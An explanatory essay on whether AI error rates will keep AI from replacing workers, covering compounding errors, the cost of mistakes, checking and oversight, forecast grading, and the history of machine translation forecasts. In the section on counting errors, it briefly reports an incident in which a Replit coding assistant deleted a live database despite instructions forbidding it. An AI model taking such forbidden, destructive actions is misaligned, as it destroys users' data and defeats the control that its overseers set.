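# Forecasts that AI errors would block automation: the record in translation, radiology, driving and coding

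## What does it mean to say that errors will keep AI from replacing workers?

In June 2016 the transport engineer Steven Shladover forecast in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* that cars able to drive themselves in every situation would not arrive until 2075. Human drivers went about 3.3 million hours between fatal crashes, and Shladover thought software would need decades to match them.

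The reliability argument is the claim that AI makes too many errors to replace the people who do a job, and will continue to for some stated or implied time. Translators, radiologists and programmers have all heard some version of it about their own work. Unlike the claim that machines cannot really think, or that customers prefer dealing with a person, it rests on how often the machine gets the work wrong, which people can measure.

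Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sorts current opinion on AI and work into three camps. Much of the disagreement between two of them, the "patient" and the "alarmed", is about when AI will do many work tasks reliably. The patient, among them the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think this will take more than ten years because of brittle systems, unusual cases and slow-moving organisations. The alarmed, among them Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expect it within five to ten years. The third camp, the "excited", disagree among themselves about timing and mostly stress the new jobs that AI might create.

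### Four claims in one

Forecasts of this kind are often published as a single sentence. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) recommend restating any prediction about AI in a form that events could prove false, and identifying the forecaster's unstated assumptions, before judging it. Applying their method to the reliability argument splits it into four claims.

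1. AI makes errors at some rate when it does the work.
2. The job needs a lower rate.
3. The gap will not close before some date.
4. So the people who do the job will keep it until then.

Anyone with a fair sample of the work can test the claim about AI's current error rate. The accuracy a job needs is harder to establish because most occupations have no published limit on errors, and customers, employers, insurers and courts tolerate different mistakes. The claim about when AI will reach that accuracy is the forecast about technology. The final step, from errors to jobs, is an inference about employers. It can be wrong even if the other claims are true, because an employer may accept the mistakes, or may give the machine the easy cases and keep a smaller staff for the rest.

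Forecasters do not always take that final step. Shladover wrote about errors, the standard that cars must meet and the date, but made no forecast about the jobs of taxi or truck drivers. A reader who found the article reassuring about those jobs drew a conclusion that Shladover had not stated. Armstrong and colleagues warn against adding to a prediction in this way, since restating it should produce its most reasonable testable form, not a stronger or weaker claim.

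Arguments about errors are also mixed with other reasons why AI might not replace workers. In *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction* (2026), the Wharton management professor Peter Cappelli makes two points about errors, that simple office tasks "have to be right every time" and that AI output needs checking. But he also cites the price of the tools, the effort of fitting them to a particular firm, and the small savings from cutting low-paid jobs. An AI that made no errors would remove the need for checking but not these other obstacles.

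### Counting errors

Reliability means how consistently a system does a task correctly under real conditions, including unusual cases. Average accuracy measures only part of this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to divide reliability into four parts: consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when conditions change slightly), predictability (confidence that matches the chance of being right) and safety (limits on the harm a failure does).

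Consistency matters for jobs because an employer can plan around predictable failures. Suppose two systems each succeed in 90% of their attempts at ten tasks. One always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of success at every task. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability of success, and then average over the tasks. The predictable system scores 1 and the erratic one 0.64. An employer could give the tenth task to a person and let the predictable system do the other nine alone. The work can't be divided this way with the erratic system, because it might fail on any attempt at any task.

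An average success rate also counts all failures equally, so deleting a database counts the same as formatting a date badly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most failures by AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, as harmless and a few as catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

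Many of the failures that worry people most come from situations that are rare in training and testing. Average accuracy barely reflects these failures. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 jobs and the system fails at it every time, the average falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 99% success is two nines and 99.9% is three. On 10,000 invoices, two nines means 100 mistakes and three means 10. Rabanser and colleagues give the US Federal Aviation Administration's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or nine nines per hour. Shladover's figures for American drivers in 2011 are one fatal crash per 3.3 million hours, or about six and a half nines, and one injury crash per 64,000 hours, or nearly five. The number of nines for the same drivers thus depends on which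 crashes are counted. Saying that an AI "has two nines" therefore means little without specifying which failures are counted and whether the rate is per task, per hour or per some other unit.

Crash figures like these can serve as a human baseline, which is the error rate of the people who now do the task, measured under the same conditions as the machine's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with people, calls for giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. It also proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a question about general intelligence better than one about jobs, since a hospital considering software to read scans wants to know how it compares with radiologists. It is also easy to mismatch the conditions. Shladover's numbers cover all American driving, so a car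 that runs only on mapped roads in fair weather should be compared with people driving on those roads in that weather.

Who is responsible for the result also matters. Assistive systems leave a person responsible for each decision, while autonomous systems act without one. The driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, includes this distinction. Levels one to three rely on a human for backup in an emergency, and levels four and five do not. Level four, however, covers only defined settings such as an enclosed parking garage. This is an example of restricted scope, which means limiting a system to places, inputs or conditions it handles well and leaving the rest to people. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time may be well worth using if the person using it catches most of the errors, but if nobody checks its work, all of the errors reach the customer.

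### Tasks and jobs

The reliability argument draws a conclusion about jobs from error rates on tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that "Tasks aren't jobs" (Marcus (2026), in *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)*). Cappelli says programmers spend as much as 70% of their time on things other than programming, mainly dealing with other employees. Cappelli also points out that if AI took over the reports that fill 20% of a school principal's week, each school would still need its principal.

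That last example works because a school needs one principal. A firm with fifty translators who each lose a fifth of their work could manage with forty, unless lower prices bring in more customers. So how well the gap between tasks and jobs protects workers depends on how the work divides up and on demand.

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that crossing off automated tasks one by one gives a poor picture of what remains of a job, because the tasks affect one another. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents may do better work on strategy and so become more valuable. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, formalizes this argument in a model where the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. Automating one task therefore changes how much a firm gains by automating the next.

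### Checking a forecast

Because a forecaster can be right about the machine and wrong about the workers, a single verdict on a forecast loses too much. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, treat exposure to AI, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. A similar division gives four outcomes to check for each forecast:

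- The error rate. Did the system's errors stay above the level the job needs until the forecast date?
- Deployment without a person doing the task. Did any organisation let the system do the work alone, in ordinary service and not just in a demonstration?
- The share of work taken. What part of all the trips, scans, pages or programs went to the machine?
- Employment and pay. How many people still do the job, and what do they earn?

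Years can separate these outcomes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. In his latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes in the wider economy move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by expecting one speed for everything. A working driverless taxi is good evidence that the technology is possible, but weak evidence that most taxi drivers will soon lose their jobs.

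Employment and pay also need separate figures, because they can move in opposite directions. Gans gives the example of software taking over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping. Fewer people can do the remaining work of solving problems and dealing with clients, so wages may rise while the number of clerks falls. If software instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people qualify for the rest, and employment can grow while pay drops. A forecast that "the jobs will survive" could then count as correct even though the workers earn less.

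A fifth test is whether people kept their jobs because of the machine's errors, since a forecast can be right about the jobs but wrong about the reason. In an invented example, a forecaster visits an insurance company in 2018, where 100 clerks read handwritten claims. The software misreads 4% of claims, and the company will accept no more than 1%. The forecaster predicts that this gap will last beyond 2025 and that the clerks will keep their jobs until then. In 2025 all 100 clerks still have their jobs, but the software's error rate fell below 1% in 2021. The clerks stayed because a state law requires a licensed employee to sign each claim, and because the company now receives twice as many claims.

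This forecaster was right about employment but wrong about errors. Anyone who uses the same reasoning next time will watch the error rate when they need to watch the state legislature. The reverse can also happen. The software's error rate might stay at 4%, as forecast, and the company might still replace the clerks because it finds that compensating angry customers costs less than paying 100 salaries.

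The claim that errors kept AI from replacing workers is true if those workers would have lost the work had the machine's errors fallen to the level the job needs. Nobody can rerun history, so the answer will usually be a judgement, but it can draw on evidence such as what happened in parts of the same trade where machines were already good enough, or in places where the law did not require a person.

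### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Many of these forecasts have no date. Fortune (April 2026) reported an estimate by MIT researchers that by 2029 most AI models would do between 80% and 95% of text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard, which can be checked in 2029. But the same researchers wrote that widespread automation, particularly where tolerance for errors is low, "may still be some distance away", and no future event could show that to be false. An interviewee in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Can't Replace You at Work. Here's Why* likewise thought that generative AI had a long way to go before it could work autonomously and predictably. Marcus says more specifically that radical advances "could be a decade or more away", but the words "could be" make this forecast compatible with almost any outcome.

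Forecasts without probabilities are also hard to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) studied past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence. A forecaster who is right half the time has a good record if they claimed 50% confidence, but a bad one if they claimed 90%. In a review of well-known futurists, Luu found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score and most of Jacque Fresco's too far in the future to judge.

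Forecasts are hard to grade when they use vague terms such as "reliable". Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks what accuracy would count. Terms can also change meaning before a forecast comes due. Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" originally meant a car with no driver, on board or remote, and that people imagined owning one. Now it means a taxi service. In 2018 Brooks predicted that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and he had in mind cars that needed no human help. The cars of Waymo, Google's taxi company, use remote assistance, in which the software requests guidance from staff away from the vehicle when it is uncertain. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks decided to count such services, which made his prediction easier to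 prove wrong, and still expected it to hold. When a term has shifted, it seems fair to state both the old and new meanings and check whether the grade depends on the difference.

People mostly hear about forecasts on AI errors and jobs because somebody later wanted to mock or celebrate them, so a success rate calculated from the famous ones would not mean much. Marcus cites Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists and Sergey Brin's 2012 promise of driverless cars everywhere by 2017. Cappelli cites the household robots of the 1964 World's Fair and the claim that truck drivers would be obsolete by 2019. All of these overrated the machines. Cautious forecasts have failed too. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of a plane for ten people that nobody would ever build a bigger one. Muehlhauser noticed that writers on both sides of the debate over long-range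 forecasting pick the examples that suit them. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes one remedy, which is to choose forecasters by some rule other than their fame for being right. The researchers there examined predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

Finally, readers sometimes take "not yet" to mean "never", or to mean that the event will happen on the date mentioned. Shladover used to say that fully automated driving would not be feasible until after 2040, and found people quoting this as a prediction that it would arrive in 2040. Brooks avoids this confusion by labeling predictions "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. A "no earlier than" forecast counts as correct however late the event happens, though. Brooks predicted that people would land on Mars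 no earlier than 2032, and now calls that wildly optimistic but still expects to mark it as not wrong.

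## How can errors stop a machine from taking over a job?

A machine that gets almost every step right can still fail at most of its jobs if each job has many steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A job of 100 steps therefore succeeds about 37% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time when each step is 99.9% reliable.

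This arithmetic applies only when the steps depend on one another. A program that reads 100 separate invoices at 99% accuracy gets about 99 of them right, and somebody can fix the other one. If a program closes a company's accounts in 100 steps, each using figures from the step before, one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Compounding errors are therefore a much stronger argument against automating long projects than against automating long queues of small items.

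### Do errors have to compound?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this arithmetic to argue against language models in a debate at New York University in March 2023. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the ones before. On a slide from a Harvard talk a year later, LeCun (2024) writes *e* for the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, and he concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

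If the formula describes real models, long answers will almost always contain an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that at one error per 1,000 tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer falls to half by about 700 tokens, roughly a page of text. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its three assumptions: that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one.

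The error rate is probably not constant from token to token. Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that an answer's correctness depends on a few decision points and that most tokens hardly matter. If a 10,000-token report contains 20 decision points and the model gets each right 99% of the time, the report will be correct about 82% of the time. If every token had to be right at that same rate, the chance of a correct report would be near zero.

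A model's error rate can also rise as a task goes on. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test had the wrong total more than half the time within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more new mistakes. This happened with larger models too, but not with models trained to reason at length before answering, which also stayed accurate for far longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 could do more than 2,100 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, or about one error per 10,000 steps.

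Sinha and colleagues also use the compounding formula to calculate how many steps a model can complete with success rate *s*. The answer is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy on each step. For a 50% success rate, that gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy thus makes the jobs the model can finish about ten times longer. A forecaster who relies on compounding to rule out long projects should therefore also expect rapid change once accuracy is high.

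The most important assumption is that errors are permanent. Suppose a system gets 99% of steps right, and it or something else fixes 95% of its errors before they do damage. Then only one step in 2,000 leaves a lasting error, and a 100-step task succeeds about 95% of the time, compared with 37% if no errors were fixed.

Commenters on *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* disagreed mainly about whether language models can correct their own errors. One pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can write a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. A defender of LeCun replied that a model learns to correct errors only if its training data include corrections. People leave their corrections visible in forum posts but remove them from scientific papers, so this commenter expected models to have more trouble with papers.

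*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models correcting themselves without any outside check do not reliably become more accurate and sometimes become less so. In one comparison it covers, a model that answered 66% of questions correctly fixed 27% of its own errors, while a model that answered 94% correctly fixed only 17%. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for them to spot. Fixing 27% of errors would raise the success rate on the 100-step job from 37% to about 48%, still far below 95%.

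Outside checks are much better at catching errors. Programmers can run automated tests, accountants can compare a total with a bank statement, and mathematicians can run a proof through a program that accepts only valid steps. Work with an easy and dependable check is more likely to be automated than you would expect from the machine's raw error rate.

Repeating each step and taking a vote can also help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a small, cheap model for one move at a time, and repeated each question until one answer led every other by three votes. The system completed the puzzle without error. If the model is right with probability *p* and has one tempting wrong answer, the right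 answer is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). When *p* is 99%, requiring a lead of four votes gives about a 99% chance of completing a million steps without error.

But the puzzle was an easy case for voting, because the researchers supplied the strategy and every move had one correct answer that a program could match exactly. Voting also fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. One move took 18 rounds to settle, and the researchers had to discard rambling or badly formatted answers because those were more likely to contain errors. Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting when each answer took many steps. Few jobs come already divided into a million small moves, and dividing them up takes skill.

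People also make mistakes at every step, but they still finish long projects because they or their colleagues catch errors, for example by noticing that a total looks odd. So compounding errors are a reason to expect a machine to fail at a long job only if its errors are harder to catch than a person's.

### What a mistake costs

An employer can gain from replacing a person with a machine that makes errors if the machine's total cost per item of work is lower. A person's total cost is the wage plus the error rate times the cost of an error. A machine's is the running cost, the checking cost (the time and money spent finding and fixing errors before they do harm) and the expected cost of the errors that get through.

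Suppose a person costs $20 per item and gets 2% of items wrong, while a machine costs $1 and gets 6% wrong. If an error costs $200, the person's average total per item is $20 + $4 = $24 and the machine's is $1 + $12 = $13. The machine is much cheaper even though it makes three times as many mistakes. If an error costs $2,000, the person's total is $60 and the machine's is $121. The two totals are equal when an error costs $475.

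If a checker then spends $4 worth of time on each item and catches 80% of the machine's errors, people redo the caught items at $20 each, with the usual 2% error rate. When each error costs $2,000, the total is about $32 per item: $1 for the machine, $4 for the check, about $1 for redoing items, $24 for errors the checker misses and $2 for errors in the redone items.

| Arrangement | Cost per item at $200 an error | Cost per item at $2,000 an error |
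|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $24 | $60 |
| Machine alone | $13 | $121 |
| Machine with checker | $9 | $32 |
| Person with checker | $25 | $33 |

With the checker in place, the employer pays for about $5 of human labour per item instead of $20. If the volume of work and the hourly wage stay the same, 25 people can do the work of 100. This is probably the most common way the reliability argument goes wrong about jobs, because most of the workers lose theirs even though the machine is too unreliable to work alone.

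The last row of the table is better for the workers, though. The employer could also check people's work, which at $2,000 per error costs almost the same as using the checked machine. Above about $2,100 per error the checked person is cheaper, and at $10,000 the person costs $68 and the machine $136. Errors protect jobs best where mistakes are so expensive that employers already pay for careful work and for someone to check it.

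The calculation also depends on who pays for the mistake. If an error does $2,000 of harm but the firm bears only $200 of it and customers bear the rest, the firm will choose the unchecked machine, which costs it $13, over the unchecked person, who costs it $24. A court ruling or an insurance rule that makes the firm pay in full would reverse that choice without any change in the technology.

When checking is quick, using AI can save time even on steps it does badly. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a series of steps. A person may let AI do several steps in a row and check only the final result, and the AI tries again if that result is wrong. If checking the last step takes time *t* and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂, …, the expected time is *t* divided by the product of those probabilities. In one of their examples,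 AI succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time on three steps. A person is quicker than AI at each of the first two steps considered alone, and giving AI only the third takes 35.4 units of time. Letting AI attempt all three and checking only at the end takes 15.6, even though about three attempts in four fail.

The saving comes from skipping the checks in between, which assumes that the final check catches every failure and that a failure wastes only the time needed to try again. Those assumptions are reasonable for drafting a chart but not for sending a payment. Demirer and colleagues also find that better AI may change little for a while and then make it worthwhile to reorganise several steps at once. An employer's lack of interest in a machine is therefore weak evidence of what that employer will do when the machine becomes more accurate.

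### How much work each nine takes

Even where a job does need a very low error rate, people who expect errors to block automation still have to explain why machines will take years to reach that rate. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave an influential explanation in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called progress in reliability a "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy had taken a faultless ride in one of Waymo's cars around 2014 and thought the product was close, but the product still took many years.

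Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in those five years. At that pace, going from a 90% demonstration to 99.999% would take roughly seven to ten years. An impressive demonstration is therefore a poor guide to when a machine will be ready for work in which failures do a lot of damage. Karpathy thought the same applied to serious software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data, but not to casual programming projects.

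The rule is about work rather than time, though, so a company that doubles its effort should reach the next nine in about half the time. The rule also doesn't specify how many nines a job needs or how many the machine starts with. Patel objected that much of the decade spent on driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have. Moving such a model into a new occupation might then be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy was unsure how much carries over and said that the models still have many gaps.

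The evidence that each extra nine of reliability takes equal effort is mostly engineers' experience. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance (2022) roughly estimates that human drivers make a fatal mistake in one of ten billion decisions, and similarly claims that each nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort. Neither Karpathy nor alyssavance gives measurements of that effort.

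Testing gets harder with each added nine of reliability, as from 99.9% to 99.99%. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, and for less than once in 10,000, about 30,000. Standard test sets are often too small. alyssavance gives the example of a well-known handwriting test with 10,000 images, a handful of them ambiguous, which engineers can't use to distinguish a system with three nines from one with five. Rare cases cause much of the difficulty, since engineers have to find them before they can fix them.

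Some ways of adding a nine of reliability are easier than improving the machine. An independent check that catches 90% of errors adds one, and restricting the machine's scope can add more. A commenter on alyssavance's post suggested that existing software could reach six or seven nines on the handwriting test if it gave no answer for the most confusing 0.2% of images. Another doubted that this would work for complicated tasks, because a system would first have to detect which cases confuse it.

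### When one weak step spoils the rest

The Challenger space shuttle broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 theory of production after the seal. In the theory, the qualities of all the steps multiply together, so one bad step ruins good work on the others.

Because the success rates of each step multiply, a firm loses the most value from an unreliable machine when the other steps are done well. For example, a firm that makes a product in ten steps might replace a person who gets the last step right 99% of the time with a machine that gets it right 90% of the time. If the other nine steps each succeed 99% of the time, the firm loses about 8% of the product's potential value. If they each succeed only 90% of the time, it loses about 3.5%, because much of the output was already faulty. On this theory, unreliable machines should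 spread first through low-quality production, and careful firms should keep people for longer.

Gans and Goldfarb add the worker's time to Kremer's theory. In their model, quality on each task rises with the hours the worker spends on it, so handing one task to a machine improves the others by freeing time for them. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the algebra. A worker with *h* hours and productivity *a*, who divides the hours equally among *n* tasks, produces (*ah*/*n*)ⁿ. If machines take over *k* tasks at quality *θ*, output becomes *θ*ᵏ(*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

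With four tasks and a 40-hour week, the worker spends ten hours on each. Automating one leaves more than 13 hours for each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, each of those tasks improves by a third, and the product of their three qualities rises by a factor of about 2.4. The machine then increases total output as long as its quality is above about 42% of the worker's. Proportional improvement is a generous assumption, and if the extra hours improved each remaining task by just 5%, the machine would need to reach about 86% of the worker's quality. In either case, a firm can gain by accepting poorer work on one task.

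Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can also raise the pay of the workers who remain, because better results on the other tasks increase the value of the tasks that only a person can do. A person who handles the one step that machines get wrong may therefore become more valuable as machines improve at the other steps.

That protection can end abruptly. Imas points out that an employer has little reason to spend $10 million automating one task if the worker must stay to do 19 others, but a strong reason if it is the last task left, because automating it saves the whole salary. So Imas worries more about truck drivers, whose work is mostly one task, than about management consultants. A reader of the article concluded that office workers' value might keep rising until their last task is automated, and then collapse. Rising pay in an occupation is therefore poor evidence that its remaining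 tasks are safe from automation.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Much of the case for using an unreliable machine depends on somebody catching its errors. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people do this badly. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch for trouble. Experiments on attention had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people start to miss things on a display where almost nothing happens.

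Lack of practice makes this worse. An operator who no longer runs the plant by hand gradually loses the skill and has a weaker sense of what the plant is doing. Yet the operator has to take over in the unusual situations that the automatic system cannot handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which need help least often, may require the most spending on operator training. If a firm installed the machine because it decides better or faster than people, the person watching also has no obvious grounds for overruling it. People may then defer to the machine when it is wrong, as radiologists have done with software that reads mammograms.

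Checkers may also look for the wrong mistakes. Another commenter on alyssavance's post observed that everyday jobs have developed around the kinds of mistakes people make. An editor knows the mistakes a tired writer makes, but may not suspect that a fluent paragraph contains an invented reference.

In the cost example, at $2,000 per error, the checked machine cost less than the unchecked person because the checker caught 80% of the machine's errors. If the checker caught fewer than about 56%, the person working alone would be cheaper. A more accurate machine does not necessarily solve this. Suppose the machine's error rate falls from 6% to 1%. The checker then sees a mistake once in 100 items instead of once in 17, and becomes less attentive, catching only 40% of errors. The share of items with an undetected error would fall only by half, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

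Where a missed error could kill someone, this is a serious reason to keep people doing the task themselves, or at least practising it regularly. In ordinary commercial work, it may have the opposite effect. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the employer spends $4,000 on checking to find at most one $2,000 mistake, so dismissing the checker and paying for the error would be cheaper.

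## Did poor quality protect translators?

The argument that machine translation would be too unreliable to replace translators is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Its most famous version comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who had worked on machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he argued that no computer working alone would match a qualified translator in the foreseeable future, using the sentence "The box was in the pen" as an example.

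### The box in the pen

The sentence "The box was in the pen" comes from a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. "Pen" could mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, so a translator into almost any other language has to choose between two words. Every reader chooses the enclosure because they know roughly how big these things are, and a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. The grammar of the passage and a dictionary are not enough to determine the right meaning.

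The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel thought this worked only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to a text. A computer could process a whole book and still not know the size of a toy box. Neighbouring words could even mislead it. A program that chose the French word *plume*, a writing pen, whenever "pen" appeared near "inkstand" would translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but would make the same choice, wrongly, for "The inkstand was in the pen".

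Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a program do the same.

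He admitted that he had no idea how common such sentences were, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But as long as they sometimes occurred, human-quality translation would need post-editing, in which a translator corrects the machine's output. He also warned of an "80% fallacy", similar to Karpathy's later point about nines. He said the last 20% of the problem would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent would never be solved.

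Some errors would also get past the post-editor. If a Russian word almost always has one meaning in chemistry papers, a machine that always uses that meaning will occasionally produce a sentence that is wrong but makes sense, so the post-editor has no reason to suspect it.

As a forecast about machines, this held for decades. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. That was too strong, as was his claim that no "imaginable" program could tell which pen the box was in. Today's language models routinely get such sentences right because they learned from enormous amounts of text. That text contained enough about toy boxes and playpens to serve as a rough version of the encyclopedia he thought absurd.

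Bar-Hillel made the best-known argument that machines would always need a translator, but he also forecast that they would need less of the translator's time. He complained that the pursuit of a perfect machine was holding up partly automatic systems, which could save "a considerable amount of qualified human translator time" on each document. A section heading in his longer paper, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, describes commercial systems of this kind as attainable in the near future.

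### What ALPAC measured

In October 1963 the US agencies that funded machine translation research asked for an outside review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) looked almost entirely at Russian scientific documents translated for American government readers. ALPAC concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that nobody had yet produced a useful machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was "in immediate prospect".

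Part of the evidence came from a 1965 reading test in which researchers gave people the same Russian documents in three versions: a human translation, raw machine output and post-edited machine output.

| Compared with readers of a human translation | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output, physics | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Post-edited output, physics | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
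| Raw output, earth sciences | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Post-edited output, earth sciences | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Machine translation was also slow. The US Air Force's system took 109 days on average to process a document, or 44 if it was urgent. Outside contractors took about 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words, or about 78 days for a 10,000-word document. Most of the Air Force's delay came from post-editing, production and queues between the stages.

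Government agencies paid between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words for translation, and ALPAC found translators willing to work for $6 or less. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. In 1962, after eight years of work, a Georgetown University team tried to produce usable translations by post-editing machine output, but this took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. Human translators were both better than the machine and very cheap, and ALPAC was puzzled that anyone wanted to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry".

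Two of ALPAC's findings suggested that poor quality would not always protect translators. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, describes the committee's estimate of total cost per reader, which included the reader's time. The committee assumed that people took twice as long to read raw machine output as a human translation, and calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. By that estimate, raw output was already cheaper in 1966 for a document with only a few readers, despite its poor quality. The committee also reported a trial of post-editing in which eight translators found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six noticed little difference. Hutchins points out that the report's main text emphasized the complaints.

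ALPAC ended most US government funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Hutchins thinks people sometimes exaggerate this, since Georgetown had already lost its funding in 1963, and projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. He agrees with the committee that the quality was poor, but faults it for ignoring the needs of business. The cut also makes the forecast harder to judge, because it left fewer researchers working on the errors and so was partly responsible for the slow progress that followed.

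### Official forecasts for the profession

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for hundreds of occupations in its *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. In *A Look at Data on Changes in our Profession* (2021), the editor of The NAJIT Observer, a blog for court interpreters and translators, called the handbook a "bible". In the handbook's *Interpreters and Translators* entry for 2006–16, the bureau wrote that technology was unlikely to reduce employment because it was "incapable of producing work comparable" to that of professionals, and it repeated this in the entry for 2008–18.

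That is the full reliability argument, including the step from errors to jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was more careful in its *Interpreters and Translators* entry for 2010–20, which kept the claim about quality but concluded only that the jobs "cannot be entirely automated". That would be true even if machines took most of the work. By 2016–26 the bureau had weakened the claim again, to "many of these jobs" and "in most cases", as shown by a copy on CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for* page. The current edition of *Interpreters and Translators* still has that wording.

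| Projection period | Jobs at the start | Jobs projected | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–16 | 41,000 | 51,000 | 24% |
| 2008–18 | 50,900 | 62,200 | 22% |
| 2010–20 | 58,400 | 83,000 | 42% |
| 2016–26 | 68,200 | 80,300 | 18% |
| 2024–34 | 75,300 | 76,600 | 2% |
| 2025–35 | 73,900 | 75,400 | 2% |

The 2016–26 figures come from Slator, a news site for the language industry, and the 2024–34 figures come from O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*. Because the bureau revises its methods, comparisons between editions are rough.

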